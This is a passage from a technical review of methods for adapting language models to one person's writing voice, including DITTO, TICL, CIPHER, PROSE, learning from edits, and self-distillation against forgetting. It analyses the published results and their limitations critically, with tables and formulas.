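The user study came closer to how someone might use DITTO. Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 people through Twitter and paid them $30 an hour. Each participant chose four email tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks. The researchers kept the other two for testing.

Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft, and on average they changed nearly half of it (a normalized edit distance of 0.43, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete rewrite). They also wrote and refined their own prompts for GPT-4, which provided a realistic baseline. For each test task, five methods wrote one email each. The participant then saw all ten possible pairs, without knowing which method wrote which email, and picked the one they preferred. This produced 320 judgments, and each method took part in 128 of them:

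| Method | Wins out of 128 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 88 | 68.8% |
| SFT | 71 | 55.5% |
| Few-shot GPT-4 | 66 | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with the participant's own prompt | 60 | 46.9% |
| Zero-shot GPT-4 | 35 | 27.3% |

The 2024 preprint, *Show, Don't Tell*, gave somewhat different figures, including 72.1% for DITTO and 60.1% for SFT, but the methods ranked in the same order.

A 7-billion-parameter model with four demonstrations beat a much larger model that had the same demonstrations in its prompt. It also did better than participants could with their own instructions. The participants were used to prompting, so the average user's own prompts would probably do worse.

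The user study's sample is small, though. Each method wrote only 32 emails, and one good email could win all four of its comparisons. DITTO and SFT were compared directly 32 times. Based on the Bradley-Terry formula, DITTO probably won about 20 of those, and coin flips would produce 20 or more wins about 11% of the time. DITTO also beat SFT on the benchmark, which makes its lead more believable than the user study alone would.

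The study also asked participants a different question from the one it asked GPT-4. Participants chose the email they preferred for the task, rather than the one that sounded more like them. Someone might choose DITTO's email because it was shorter or less gushing, even if they would never have written it. The win rates show that people liked the results, which may matter most to a user, but they are only indirect evidence about voice.

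In one published example, the models had to write an email to a friend about a new recipe in the style of the participant who wrote the *Tenet* email. Few-shot GPT-4 used capitals for emphasis and described a "bomb-diggity" pasta dish that was "lip-smackingly DEL-ISH". DITTO wrote loose, chatty sentences about a vegan lentil sauce and whether to call it "bolognesa". Shaikh and colleagues consider GPT-4's version overdone, but the participant's *Tenet* email included "N-E-WAYZ" and "mmmm-kay", so GPT-4 exaggerated a real habit that DITTO mostly dropped. DITTO's email also opened with a stock line hoping the friend was well, which the *Tenet* email didn't have.

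### Which parts of DITTO matter

To find out what each part of the method contributes, Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed one at a time and repeated the test on students' writing:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| Without pairs that compare two rounds of samples | 68.1% |
| Without pairs that set demonstrations against earlier samples | 63.6% |
| All samples drawn at the start | 57.3% |
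| Reference model replaced after each round | 45.8% |

Resampling makes a large difference. Without it, DITTO's win rate falls to about the level of SFT in the main benchmark (56.8%), although the two tests may not have used exactly the same opponents. This fits the earlier argument for keeping the rejected texts up to date.

In the ablation, the pairs between rounds contribute only 2 points, about the size of the standard error in the main benchmark. These pairs are the most likely way DITTO could outperform the person it learns from, so the ablation provides little evidence that it can.

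Replacing the reference model hurt performance the most. SPIN also replaces its reference model, which probably explains much of its poor results. Even after an initial SFT run, SPIN scored 5.2 points below SFT on students' writing and 11.8 points below on news. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) helps explain why SPIN added so little by proving that a variant of SPIN that weights every pair equally makes, on average, the same update as SFT.

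*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) found the same weakness in SPIN with a larger training set, 128 examples of problems with checkable answers. SPIN's test performance peaked early and then fell rapidly, and SFT alone also overfitted from the start. The study doesn't concern writing style, but it suggests that SPIN's trouble with seven texts was not specific to the benchmark.

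More rounds and more samples both helped DITTO. Going from one round to four raised the win rate by 31.5% in relative terms, although it dipped at the second round. Using ten samples per demonstration instead of two raised it by 21.1% and made results more even across authors. Both changes lengthen training, which already takes 15 minutes compared with 2 for SFT. The extra time matters little to one person who trains a model once, but a service with a million users would need about 217,000 more hours on a high-end graphics processor than with SFT.

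Extra demonstrations helped less after the third. Compared with a single demonstration, two raised DITTO's win rate by 5%, three by 11.9% and seven by 15.4%. Three demonstrations therefore gave about three-quarters of the improvement that seven did. This helps people who have little writing to offer, but it suggests that DITTO can't make much use of a larger collection, at least with these settings.

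The choice of demonstrations may also matter. Shaikh and colleagues had a language model rate how well each author's demonstrations fit together, and DITTO's gains over few-shot prompting tended to be larger for more cohesive sets (a correlation of 0.42). Gupta and Ishihara found a similar pattern when they prompted models to imitate reviewers. Shaikh and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a person who writes differently to friends and to professors might do better with a separate adapter for each audience.

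The base version of Mistral failed when Shaikh and colleagues tried to steer it toward a person's voice, even though base models write less like chatbots than tuned ones do and so have less of a default voice to overcome.

### Four demonstrations against 500 choices

Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with preference judgments. One author wrote four short emails, two announcing an ice cream outing for a research group and two canceling a seminar. The ice cream emails have a distinctive voice, with "EYE SCREAM" in capitals and a warning that anyone who stays away is "a melted ice cream cone". With that voice in mind, the same author then chose one draft from each of 500 pairs generated by Mistral 7B.

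The researchers trained one model with DITTO on the four emails and others with DPO on up to 500 of the choices. When plain Mistral had written the drafts, even 500 choices brought no improvement relative to DITTO. The researchers concluded that the drafts were too far from the demonstrated voice for a model to learn it from choices between them.

This result fits the earlier calculation for a rare voice better than the more hopeful argument that a model can learn habits one at a time. But that argument depends on collecting new choices as the model improves, and here all the drafts came from a fixed model.

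In another version of the test, the researchers first fine-tuned Mistral on the four emails and then collected choices between its new drafts. These choices helped, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 of them. This comparison is more informative because both methods used the four emails. It suggests that the pairs DITTO creates automatically can improve a model more than several hundred human judgments can.

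All the evidence comes from one person, who helped write the paper, supplied every demonstration and every choice, and knew what the method was supposed to achieve. The researchers call the test a preliminary approximation. They computed the win rates from only 20 pairs of outputs, so a measured 50% could easily be 30% or 70%. Demonstrations also have an advantage when the voice is unusual, as in the ice cream emails, because a chat model will almost never produce such a voice by chance. For someone whose emails resemble the plain seminar notices, 500 choices might be more than enough. The direction of the result is plausible, but the test doesn't establish that four demonstrations are generally worth 500 choices.

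### A later comparison with stronger models

Mistral 7B Instruct and the version of GPT-4 in the benchmark both date from 2023. Cho and colleagues appear to have made the only direct comparison with later models, though it is not fully independent because Cho also co-authored the published DITTO paper. They used the same two collections and trained DITTO on the same version of Mistral, again with seven texts per author. They compared it with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, using few-shot prompts and a new method called TICL (Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning).

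TICL moves DITTO's trial and error into the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model attempts a task for which a real text exists, compares its attempt with that text and explains how the styles differ. If the attempt falls short, the software adds it to the prompt as a bad example, along with the explanation.

GPT-4o judged pairs of outputs after seeing five of the author's texts. It also compared each method's outputs with what the author had really written for the same prompt, where a 50% win rate would mean that it couldn't tell the two apart:

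| Method | Against DITTO, students | Against DITTO, news | Against the author, students | Against the author, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO (Mistral 7B) | – | – | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Few-shot GPT-4o | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| TICL with GPT-4o | 53.0% | 82.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Few-shot Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| TICL with Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

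On students' writing, few-shot GPT-4o won 42.5% of its comparisons with DITTO. The original benchmark implies about 42% for GPT-4, so this part of the result holds up well. But Claude 3 Sonnet, given only the seven texts in its prompt, beat DITTO about three times out of four.

On news, the original result reversed. The first benchmark implies that few-shot GPT-4 would win only about 20% of its comparisons with DITTO, while few-shot GPT-4o won 76.5%. One possible reason is that GPT-4o is a better model than GPT-4. GPT-4o was also the judge and might favor its own writing, but it ranked Claude's texts even higher, so this can't be the whole explanation.

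The judging instructions probably mattered too. Cho and colleagues told the judge to compare eight features, including length and format, and to penalize odd or incoherent text. Fine-tuned versions of Mistral were prone to unstable outputs, with leftover formatting markers or endless repetition. The researchers discarded these outputs and sampled again until they had enough usable ones, so the table overstates DITTO's performance by leaving out failures that a user would see. News articles are also longer than the students' texts, which gives a small model more chance to become incoherent.

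Even without samples, Claude beat DITTO on 54% of the news articles, so the researchers suspected it had seen some of them in training. The students' texts are therefore the better guide. The researchers also chose the ten authors from each collection whom GPT-4o recognized most reliably. This makes the judgments more accurate, but the results may not apply to people with a less consistent style.

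DITTO's outputs beat the author's real texts only 25% of the time on students' writing and 10% on news. The lemma in the previous section allows a model to outperform its demonstrator, but these figures give no evidence that DITTO does so, at least when the goal is to sound like the author. Claude's win rates of around 50% also call for caution, because earlier experiments showed that a language model can accept an imitation even when an authorship embedding places it far from the person's own writing. The news prompts also supplied each article's opening sentence again.

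### What the comparison says about training and prompting

Cho and colleagues compared a small trained model with much larger prompted ones, so their results don't show that prompting works better than training. When both methods use the same model, the evidence favors training. In the original benchmark, DITTO beat few-shot Mistral by 24.8 points on students' writing and 42.1 points on news. TICL also did poorly with Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, which kept writing in the style of the examples the prompt labeled as bad. Small models apparently need training to learn what to avoid, while stronger ones can learn it from the prompt.

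TICL also supports DITTO's emphasis on a model's own mistakes, since bad examples seem to help most when they come from the model that learns from them. GPT-4o's win rate against the students' real texts fell from 31.0% to 18.3%, below ordinary few-shot prompting, when it used a prompt that Claude had built from Claude's own failed attempts. Having Claude write only the explanations for GPT-4o's attempts made little difference.

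A model's own drafts may not be the best rejected texts. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on one person's Amazon reviews scored lower when the rejected texts came from a model than when they came from other users. This is plausible, because comparing a person's text with a model's draft mostly shows how people differ from chatbots, while comparing it with someone else's text shows how that person differs from other people. Adding other people's writing to DITTO's ranking would be easy to try, although those texts would not reflect the model's current faults.

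CoPE, the method in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025), also uses model-written drafts as rejected text, but it samples three for each prompt and uses a reward function to choose which one to reject. This could reduce the problem of rejecting a draft that was already good enough. The researchers compared CoPE with personal SFT adapters and other baselines, but not with DITTO.

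*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) also uses the name DITTO, but for a different method that trains models to simulate people's behavior from written feedback. Its results are not a replication of the method described here.

No published study appears to have trained a current model with DITTO and compared it with the same model under a good few-shot prompt. That experiment would separate the effect of the method from the effect of model size. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results from training GPT-4o on whole books with SFT suggest that training can still add a great deal to a strong model. It is not known whether DITTO could do the same with seven texts, and better prompting has raised the standard it would have to beat.

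## Learning from edits and from inferred descriptions of style

Many people already correct the drafts that chatbots write for them, so learning from those corrections requires no extra work from them. An edit also provides more information than a demonstration because it includes both the draft the user rejected and the version they settled on, and the amount they changed is a rough measure of how bad the draft was. Both texts cover the same content, which avoids much of DITTO's difficulty in separating style from subject. If someone changes "I would greatly appreciate it" to "could you" and leaves the rest of the email alone, the change almost certainly concerns style.

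The drawback is that the edited text keeps wording the user never chose. How much harm this does depends on how training uses the edit.

### Inferring a description from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a framework called PRELUDE around this idea. In each round, a model writes a draft and the user edits it. The aim is to reduce the total editing over many rounds, measured as the number of tokens the user inserts, deletes or replaces (the Levenshtein distance). Their method, CIPHER, leaves the model's weights alone and builds up a list of written style descriptions. For each new request, it takes four steps:

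1. It turns the request into a vector and finds up to five similar earlier requests.
2. A language model merges the descriptions stored with those requests into one.
3. The model writes a draft with the merged description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft. If the changes are small, CIPHER stores the description it just used. If not, it asks the model what preference would explain the edits and stores the answer.

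GPT-4 wrote the drafts and simulated the user, for 200 rounds of summaries and 200 of emails. The user had a hidden preference for each kind of document. For an email about a personal problem, for example, the preference was "informal, conversational, short, no closing".

| Method | Tokens edited, summaries | Tokens edited, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
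| Five earlier edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 32% for summaries and 68% for emails. A different way of comparing requests raised the reduction for emails to 73%. Using a single description of style for all documents produced worse summaries than no learning, so a person who writes differently to friends and professors probably needs more than one description.

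These gains probably overstate the benefit for real people. The simulated user worked from a short list of adjectives, and CIPHER only had to recover that list. Gröner and Chiou tested a simpler method on eight human editors, keeping one running list of preferences for each person. The amount of editing fell over ten rounds, but all eight seemed to be just cutting sentences, with little or no rephrasing. The model's notes also had gaps. In one case, the model noted that the user had shortened a summary significantly but didn't record a target length, and later summaries didn't get shorter.

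### Three ways to train on an edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study what happens when edits change the model's weights instead. If y is the draft for prompt x and y′ is the edited version, training can use them in three ways:

- As a demonstration. SFT raises the probability of y′ and ignores y.
- As a preference pair. DPO treats y′ as the preferred text and y as the rejected one.
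- As a cost. A separate model learns to predict how much the user will change a draft, c(x, y), and reinforcement learning then lowers this cost, with the usual KL penalty.

The ideal policy, π*, is the exact solution from the first section with −c as the reward. To prove anything about learning this policy, Misra and colleagues need a model of how people edit. They write q(y′|x, y) for the probability that the user turns y into y′, and assume a "balance equation":

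$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

One assumption is that if y′ is four times as likely as y under the ideal policy, the user turns y into y′ four times as often as the reverse. Another is that the user has a probability of at least γ of turning any draft directly into the best possible text.

Suppose the model opens 90% of its email drafts with a stock greeting and 10% with a blunt one, but the user wants 80% to be blunt. A diligent user might change 40% of the stock greetings to blunt ones and 10% of the blunt greetings to stock ones. After editing, 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 45% of the emails open bluntly, and SFT teaches the model to match that rate.

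DPO learns only from the greetings that changed. The blunt greeting wins in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of emails and loses in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which gives odds of 36 to 1. With α = 1, DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of 1 to 9 by 36, giving 4 to 1, or 80%, which is the rate the user wanted.

| User | Stock greetings changed | Blunt greetings changed | Blunt after SFT | Blunt after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
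| Diligent | 40% | 10% | 45% | 80% |
| Lazy | 4% | 1% | 13.5% | 80% |

SFT trains the model to reproduce whatever the user left unchanged, so it works less well when the user is lazy about editing. DPO then needs more emails to collect the same number of edits, but it eventually reaches the same result.

Misra and colleagues prove general versions of this. With SFT, an error can remain however much data there is. Their bound on it grows with 1 − γ and with the distance between the reference model and the ideal policy. DPO has no such floor, because the balance equation makes the pairs follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with −c/α as the reward. (The paper leaves out the division by α, which is correct only for α = 1.)

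DPO needs pairs that cover the differences that matter. Learning from cost needs a simple cost function and a model that already writes some good drafts. The number of edits it requires includes a term that grows with the average of (π*/π_ref)² over the model's drafts. If the user's voice appears in one draft in 100,000, that average is about 100,000. The rarity of the user's voice also limits choosing between drafts.

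The balance equation fits some real editing badly. Gröner and Chiou's participants cut sentences and rarely added any. Under the equation, someone who often shortens texts and never lengthens them must have zero probability of wanting the longer version, so DPO would push the model toward ever shorter texts. The assumption about γ is also doubtful, since people may never notice some of the phrases that differ between a draft and their own best version.

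### Results with simulated editors

The experiments used the same kinds of summaries and emails as PRELUDE, with Llama 3.1 8B as the writer and Qwen3 32B as the user. A "strong" user edited each draft to meet every hidden preference, while a "weak" user picked a random subset of the preferences each time. Each training set had 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. In the test, a strong user edited 200 new drafts, and the score is the number of words changed divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better:

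| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For the last row, the software picked a model for each request, favoring those whose output had needed the least editing so far and occasionally trying the others. This approach had the smallest worst-case gap from the best method. Misra and colleagues didn't run the cost-based method because the version they analyzed is hard to implement.

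On summaries, SFT on a weak user's edits achieved almost nothing, as predicted. On emails, the difference between the two users was too small to tell whether the prediction held. DPO worked with weak users' edits, but a strong user's edits made its summaries worse than those from no training, which the theory doesn't explain. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring. Likelihood displacement may have contributed, since a draft and its edited version share most of their wording.

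The main obstacle to using these results for one person is the amount of data needed. Someone who edits ten drafts a day would need nearly three years to produce 10,000 edits. Collecting edits from many users would be faster, but it would bring back the problem of pooled preferences. No human made edits in these experiments, and the researchers list a human study as future work.

### What people leave in an edited draft

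The human evidence comes from a study by Baumler and colleagues. Participants felt that the AI drafts they had edited sounded like them, although LUAR placed these texts closer to AI writing. Each participant chose six writing tasks and wrote two of the texts unaided. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their notes into a draft of about 150 words, which they edited for at least two minutes.

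On tasks where participants gave personal style the highest importance, editing raised the text's average similarity to their own unaided writing from 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered its similarity to AI text from 0.73 to 0.69. By this measure, editing closed a little over 40% of the gap between the two similarity scores.

LUAR may exaggerate what remained. Each person's voice was represented by only two unaided texts, written for different tasks from the edited ones, and a person's style can differ between, say, a wedding vow and an apology. Given one unaided text, LUAR also ranked the same person's other text first among 81 candidates only 45% of the time. But the wording of the edited texts also suggests that the drafts' style persisted. The words "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts that participants edited and at most once in the unaided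 texts, yet participants removed each of them only twice. They also removed just 23% of the 254 em dashes, although em dashes are a well-known sign of AI writing. They did add contractions, which became five times as common.

Even so, when asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 participants chose editing an AI draft, 20 chose writing alone and 3 chose using the AI draft as it was.

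The leftover wording matters for DITTO because participants in its user study could start from GPT-4 drafts, and they kept a little over half of the text on average. If an edited email still includes "I truly appreciate", the initial SFT run makes that phrase more likely, just as it would a phrase the user chose. The later DPO steps have little effect on the phrase while the model's samples also contain it. Once the samples drop it, the phrase is one of the differences between them and the demonstration, so DPO makes it more likely again.

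Using the original draft and its edited version as a preference pair has a different weakness. The unchanged parts largely cancel out, so DPO learns from what the user changed and leaves the default phrases the user left in about as common as before. Edits are therefore safer as preference pairs than as demonstrations. A user who also has text written from scratch could use it for the demonstrations, since it shows what they would have said, and keep the edits, which show what they object to, for the preference pairs.

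### Whether felt or measured likeness should count

If participants are happy with a text that LUAR places closer to a chatbot's writing than to theirs, it isn't obvious that LUAR's score should outweigh their judgment. One participant added two lines to a draft, with a typo and no spaces after the commas, and LUAR similarity to that person's unaided writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. It fell to 0.70 after the researchers corrected the typo and spacing, so more than 40% of the gain came from what most people would call mistakes. The participant left out those spaces in their unaided writing too, but few people would want an assistant to reproduce that habit. Baumler and colleagues also warn that a tool that flagged leftover AI traits could encroach on users' autonomy by defining for them what it means to sound like themselves.

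However, people can easily miss what they aren't looking for. Someone who has heard about em dashes may check for those and overlook a sentence pattern that appears in every draft.

How strictly a draft is checked should depend on its use. For a single email, the sender's own judgment is enough, because they know what they want to say and will take responsibility for it. Training data needs a stricter test, because a phrase missed in one careless edit can turn up in every later email. The model may also drift away from the person's own style. As it learns from edited drafts, its new drafts look more familiar and the user edits less, which a method that measures the amount of editing would count as success. An authorship embedding can detect this drift if the drafts are compared with text the person wrote without the model.

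### Descriptions checked against a person's texts

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, avoid the draft's influence by learning from texts that the user writes separately. Their method, PROSE, takes a task description and the user's own text for it, and produces a list of preferences:

1. It retrieves up to three relevant earlier texts by the user, merges the preferences stored with them, and has the model attempt the same task.
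2. The model compares its attempt with the user's text and revises the description to reduce the difference. It then tries again with the new description, up to five times.
3. PROSE splits the descriptions into single preferences, such as "use emojis".
4. The model scores how well each of the user's relevant texts supports each preference, from −2 to 2. PROSE drops preferences whose average score is too low.

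The check in step 4 is meant to remove preferences that fit only one text. In one case, it removed an instruction, drawn from the subject of one passage, to include personal details about characters.

For the tests, GPT-4o played users with invented preferences and wrote five texts for each. A language model then scored new outputs on how clearly they showed the true preferences, again from −2 to 2. These are averages over four writing models:

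| In the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's description | 0.14 |
| Description from a CIPHER-like procedure with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 |
| PROSE's description | 1.07 |
| The user's texts | 1.37 |
| PROSE's description and the user's texts | 1.49 |
| The true preferences | 1.83 |

The researchers report a 33% improvement over CIPHER on the scale from the first row to the last. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from better-worded prompts, and most of the rest came from repeated revision. Checking preferences against other texts added less than two points.

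The user's texts alone did better than any inferred description. But with GPT-4o as the writer, PROSE scored about the same as the texts (1.35 against 1.32), so a stronger model may describe style better. Descriptions worked well for tone, such as "be sharply critical", while texts worked better for overall form, such as writing in the style of a tweet. Sixteen human judges preferred texts combined with a description to texts alone 69.4% of the time.

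A simpler version is already practical for everyday tools. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a writing assistant in which GPT-4o reduces a short sample to five descriptors of features such as tone, formality and sentence structure, then adds them to every prompt. But Sawant's blog study suggests caution, because style profiles made posts match more of the listed traits without reliably bringing them closer to the blogger's writing, as measured by LUAR.

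### Small models that write rules for a larger one

A fixed description can't give much detail about how a person handles each kind of request. In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) train a small model, called a preference agent, to write new rules for each request. To prepare the training data, a large model reduces each of the person's texts to bullet points and writes its own version from them. It then compares that version with the real text and writes rules that would make the two match. The small model, Llama 3 8B, learns to produce these rules from the bullet points alone. For a new request, it writes the rules, usually 100 to 150 tokens, and the large model follows them.

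The large model's weights never change, so it can be a commercial model. The small model needs training on more than a few texts. The product-review dataset, for example, had 22,500 entries from 15 people. The other two datasets were Enron emails and articles from *The New Yorker*. For the articles, the target was the magazine's style rather than one writer's.

| Opponent | Agent's win rate, GPT-4o as judge | Agent's win rate, human judges |
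|---|---|---|
| Large model with a few samples | 62.0% | 73.4% |
| Large model without samples | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3 8B fine-tuned directly on the texts | 83.9% | 92.2% |
| Agent trained on rules written without a comparison | 63.4% | 52.0% |

The third row compares a large model that follows rules with a small weight-trained model that writes the whole text itself, so its wide margin is weak evidence against weight training. Human judges disliked the small model's invented facts, which have little to do with voice. The first row is a better guide, and it shows a moderate advantage over weight training.

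To test whether the agents had learned individual habits, the researchers trained five agents, each on a different Enron sender, and tested each one on all five senders' emails. Agents generally did best on the sender they had learned from. But the test used BERTScore, which mostly reflects meaning, so the result may partly reflect each sender's typical content rather than their style.

How well a plain-English rule worked depended partly on which person or model wrote it. Rules written by expert annotators led to results 16.8% worse than rules the model wrote itself, and Llama models followed rules from Llama better than rules from GPT-4. A word like "concise" apparently means slightly different things to different models and to the people writing the rules.

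### Explaining the model's own mistakes

TICL, the method Cho and colleagues compared with DITTO, adds the model's failed attempts to the prompt, along with explanations of how they differ from the person's real texts. It starts with seven texts and their prompts, plus two more for checking progress. For each attempt, the prompt includes other texts by the same person as examples. The model also judges whether the attempt is good enough, and if it is, the software leaves it out. The model then attempts the next task with the updated prompt.

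After four passes, the prompt can hold up to 28 failed attempts. The software tests the prompt on the two spare texts along the way and keeps the best version. Working on one task at a time avoids repeating the same mistake in the prompt, which happened when the model attempted every task first. Leaving out good attempts also addresses a weakness in DITTO, which rejects every sample, including good ones.

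Cho and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured how often GPT-4o, as judge, chose the output over the student's real text:

| Version | GPT-4o as writer | Claude 3 Sonnet as writer |
|---|---|---|
| Full TICL | 31.0% | 54.5% |
| Last prompt instead of the best one | 22.5% | 54.0% |
| Bad examples without explanations | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| The person's texts only | 21.0% | 43.5% |

Explanations account for about three-quarters of the gain over the person's texts alone. With GPT-4o, choosing the best prompt mattered just as much, which suggests that more explanations don't always help. Overall, TICL made "additionally" and "therefore" rarer and "honestly" and "so why" more common. In a response about whether a school had invaded a student's privacy, for example, the student writer ended with "Thanks for your time." GPT-4o ended with "Thank you for your inquiry" when given samples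 alone, and with "Thanks for hearing me out on this matter!" when using TICL.

Analyzing the person's style in general did not have this effect. When GPT-4o had to analyze the samples before writing, its win rate against the students fell from 21% to 12%. Another baseline searched for the best general instruction and used no samples. It produced sensible advice such as "rhetorical devices, simple sentence structures, and easy vocabulary", but never beat a real text. Comparing the model's attempt with the real text seems to be what helps. PROSE also improved when the model could see its own attempt, though by only about four points. Shashidhar and colleagues' human judges barely noticed the difference, so the benefit probably depends on how the method uses the comparison.

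### Written instructions compared with trained weights

An advantage of a written description over an adapter is that the user can read it. Someone who sees "prefers a formal tone" can delete the line or limit it to work emails, but they can't interpret the numbers in a LoRA adapter. A readable description can still be wrong. In the PRELUDE summaries, CIPHER's description was closest to the right preference in only 48% of rounds, against 20% for guessing. The user's corrections may not work as intended either, given how much worse the hand-written rules did. TICL's prompt is also readable, but few people would want to read the 28 failed essays in it.

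The methods differ in when they need extra computation. CIPHER adds up to three model calls to each request. PROSE used about six times as many tokens to infer a user's preferences as a single round of inference would, but its finished description is roughly a tenth as long as the texts it replaces. TICL does its extra computation in advance and then sends a long prompt with every request, although providers can store a repeated prompt and charge less for it. An adapter needs a training run, after which the prompt can be just the request.

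Prompts work with closed models, which is probably their main practical advantage because the strongest models are often closed. However, they reduce privacy because the provider receives the person's texts or a summary of them. Chakravorty instead requires that personal documents, and all training text made from them, stay on the user's machine. That system must also work without any style instruction or sample in the prompt, so the adapter alone has to reproduce the person's voice.

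The strongest argument for training weights is that some features of a person's style are ones nobody can name. A description helps only with features that a model notices, puts into words and then follows. It might record "informal" and miss that someone starts replies with "right," or never uses a semicolon. SFT doesn't need a description, because every token of a demonstration contributes to the loss. Results from fine-tuning on whole books suggest that this can capture a lot, though Chakravorty's adapter, trained on a few hundred paragraphs, hardly changed sentence length or comma use. Methods that keep real texts in the prompt fall in between, since the model can imitate a habit that no description mentions.

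The benchmarks for inferred descriptions can't settle this. PRELUDE and PROSE's tests both define a user as a list of named preferences, so a perfect description always exists and the tests can't measure whether descriptions miss traits that can't be named. A fair test would use real people's unaided writing and give the same model either a description, a set of samples or an adapter trained on the same texts. None of these studies ran such a test. A description is easier to undo than fine-tuning, because the user can delete a bad rule and get the original model back. Gao and colleagues also prefer to leave the original model unchanged, because fine-tuning can harm its performance on other tasks and undermine the safety testing it has already passed.

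## Forgetting after personal tuning, and self-distillation as a remedy

Training a model on one person's writing can damage abilities unrelated to style. Shaikh and colleagues noticed that models tuned with DITTO often refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code."

To measure the damage, they picked one student at random and ran that student's model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. Mistral solved 31% of the problems on its first attempt without the student's adapter and 13% with it. They tested no other students' adapters, so the harm from those could be larger or smaller.

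Their fix was to switch the adapter off for tasks that don't need it. Before each problem, they prompted plain Mistral with the student's demonstrations and the new task to choose between the specialized and the general model. With this router, the score returned to 31%. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that the router perfectly identifies which tasks suit the adapter. But HumanEval contains only programming problems, so a router that always chose the general model would also have scored 31%. The test therefore doesn't show whether their router would switch the adapter back on for a task like writing an email.

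The damage lasts only while the adapter is active, but switching it off can't help with requests that need both the person's voice and another skill, such as an email explaining a software bug or a cover letter that must stay under 200 words.

### Why training on essays affects code

A model uses the same weights for every prompt. In its simplest form, an adapter adds the product of two vectors, b and a, to a weight matrix. If h is the hidden vector that enters this layer, the output changes by:

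$$\Delta = b\,(a \cdot h)$$

Training on essays turns the vector a toward the hidden vectors that essays produce. If a programming prompt produces a hidden vector of the same length, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the essay vectors, it receives half the change that essays do. Hidden vectors mostly point in similar directions, so few prompts are entirely unaffected.

Nothing in the training data counteracts the change, either. DITTO's loss compares responses to the demonstrations' prompts, so it doesn't penalize the model for becoming worse at code.

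The refusals could also be imitation. The students in this collection wrote about controversial topics, and a model trained to write like one of them may answer a programming question as that student would. HumanEval scores don't show whether a model has lost the ability to program or is refusing to answer.

### A model that learns from itself

Researchers call this kind of damage catastrophic forgetting, and SFT often causes it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) as a remedy. Distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities of a teacher model. In SDFT, both are the same model, and the teacher's advantage is that its prompt includes a demonstration. For each prompt x with demonstration c, training takes four steps:

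1. The student, which sees only x, writes a response y.
2. The teacher sees x, the demonstration and an instruction to answer with a response of its own. For each position in the student's response, it gives its probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at those positions toward the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move 1–5% of the way toward the student's, so the teacher gradually changes too.

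If π is the student and π̄ is the teacher, the loss is:

$$L_{\mathrm{SDFT}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Suppose the student opens 90% of emails with a stock greeting and 10% with a blunt one. With a demonstration that opens bluntly in its prompt, the teacher gives the stock greeting 60% and the blunt one 40%. Training moves the student's probability of a blunt greeting toward 40%, and the change remains when no demonstration is in the prompt.

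The researchers' theory uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from student to teacher. Minimizing that version is equivalent to maximizing an implicit reward:

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

A text gets a high reward if seeing the demonstration makes the model more likely to write it. In the example, the blunt greeting gets log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39 and the stock one gets log(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.41. SDFT is therefore related to inverse reinforcement learning, but it derives the reward from how an example changes the model's probabilities instead of fitting a reward separately. The version in the first formula worked better in practice. It weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, so it can raise the probability of a token that the student hardly ever writes.

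### How much SDFT learns and forgets

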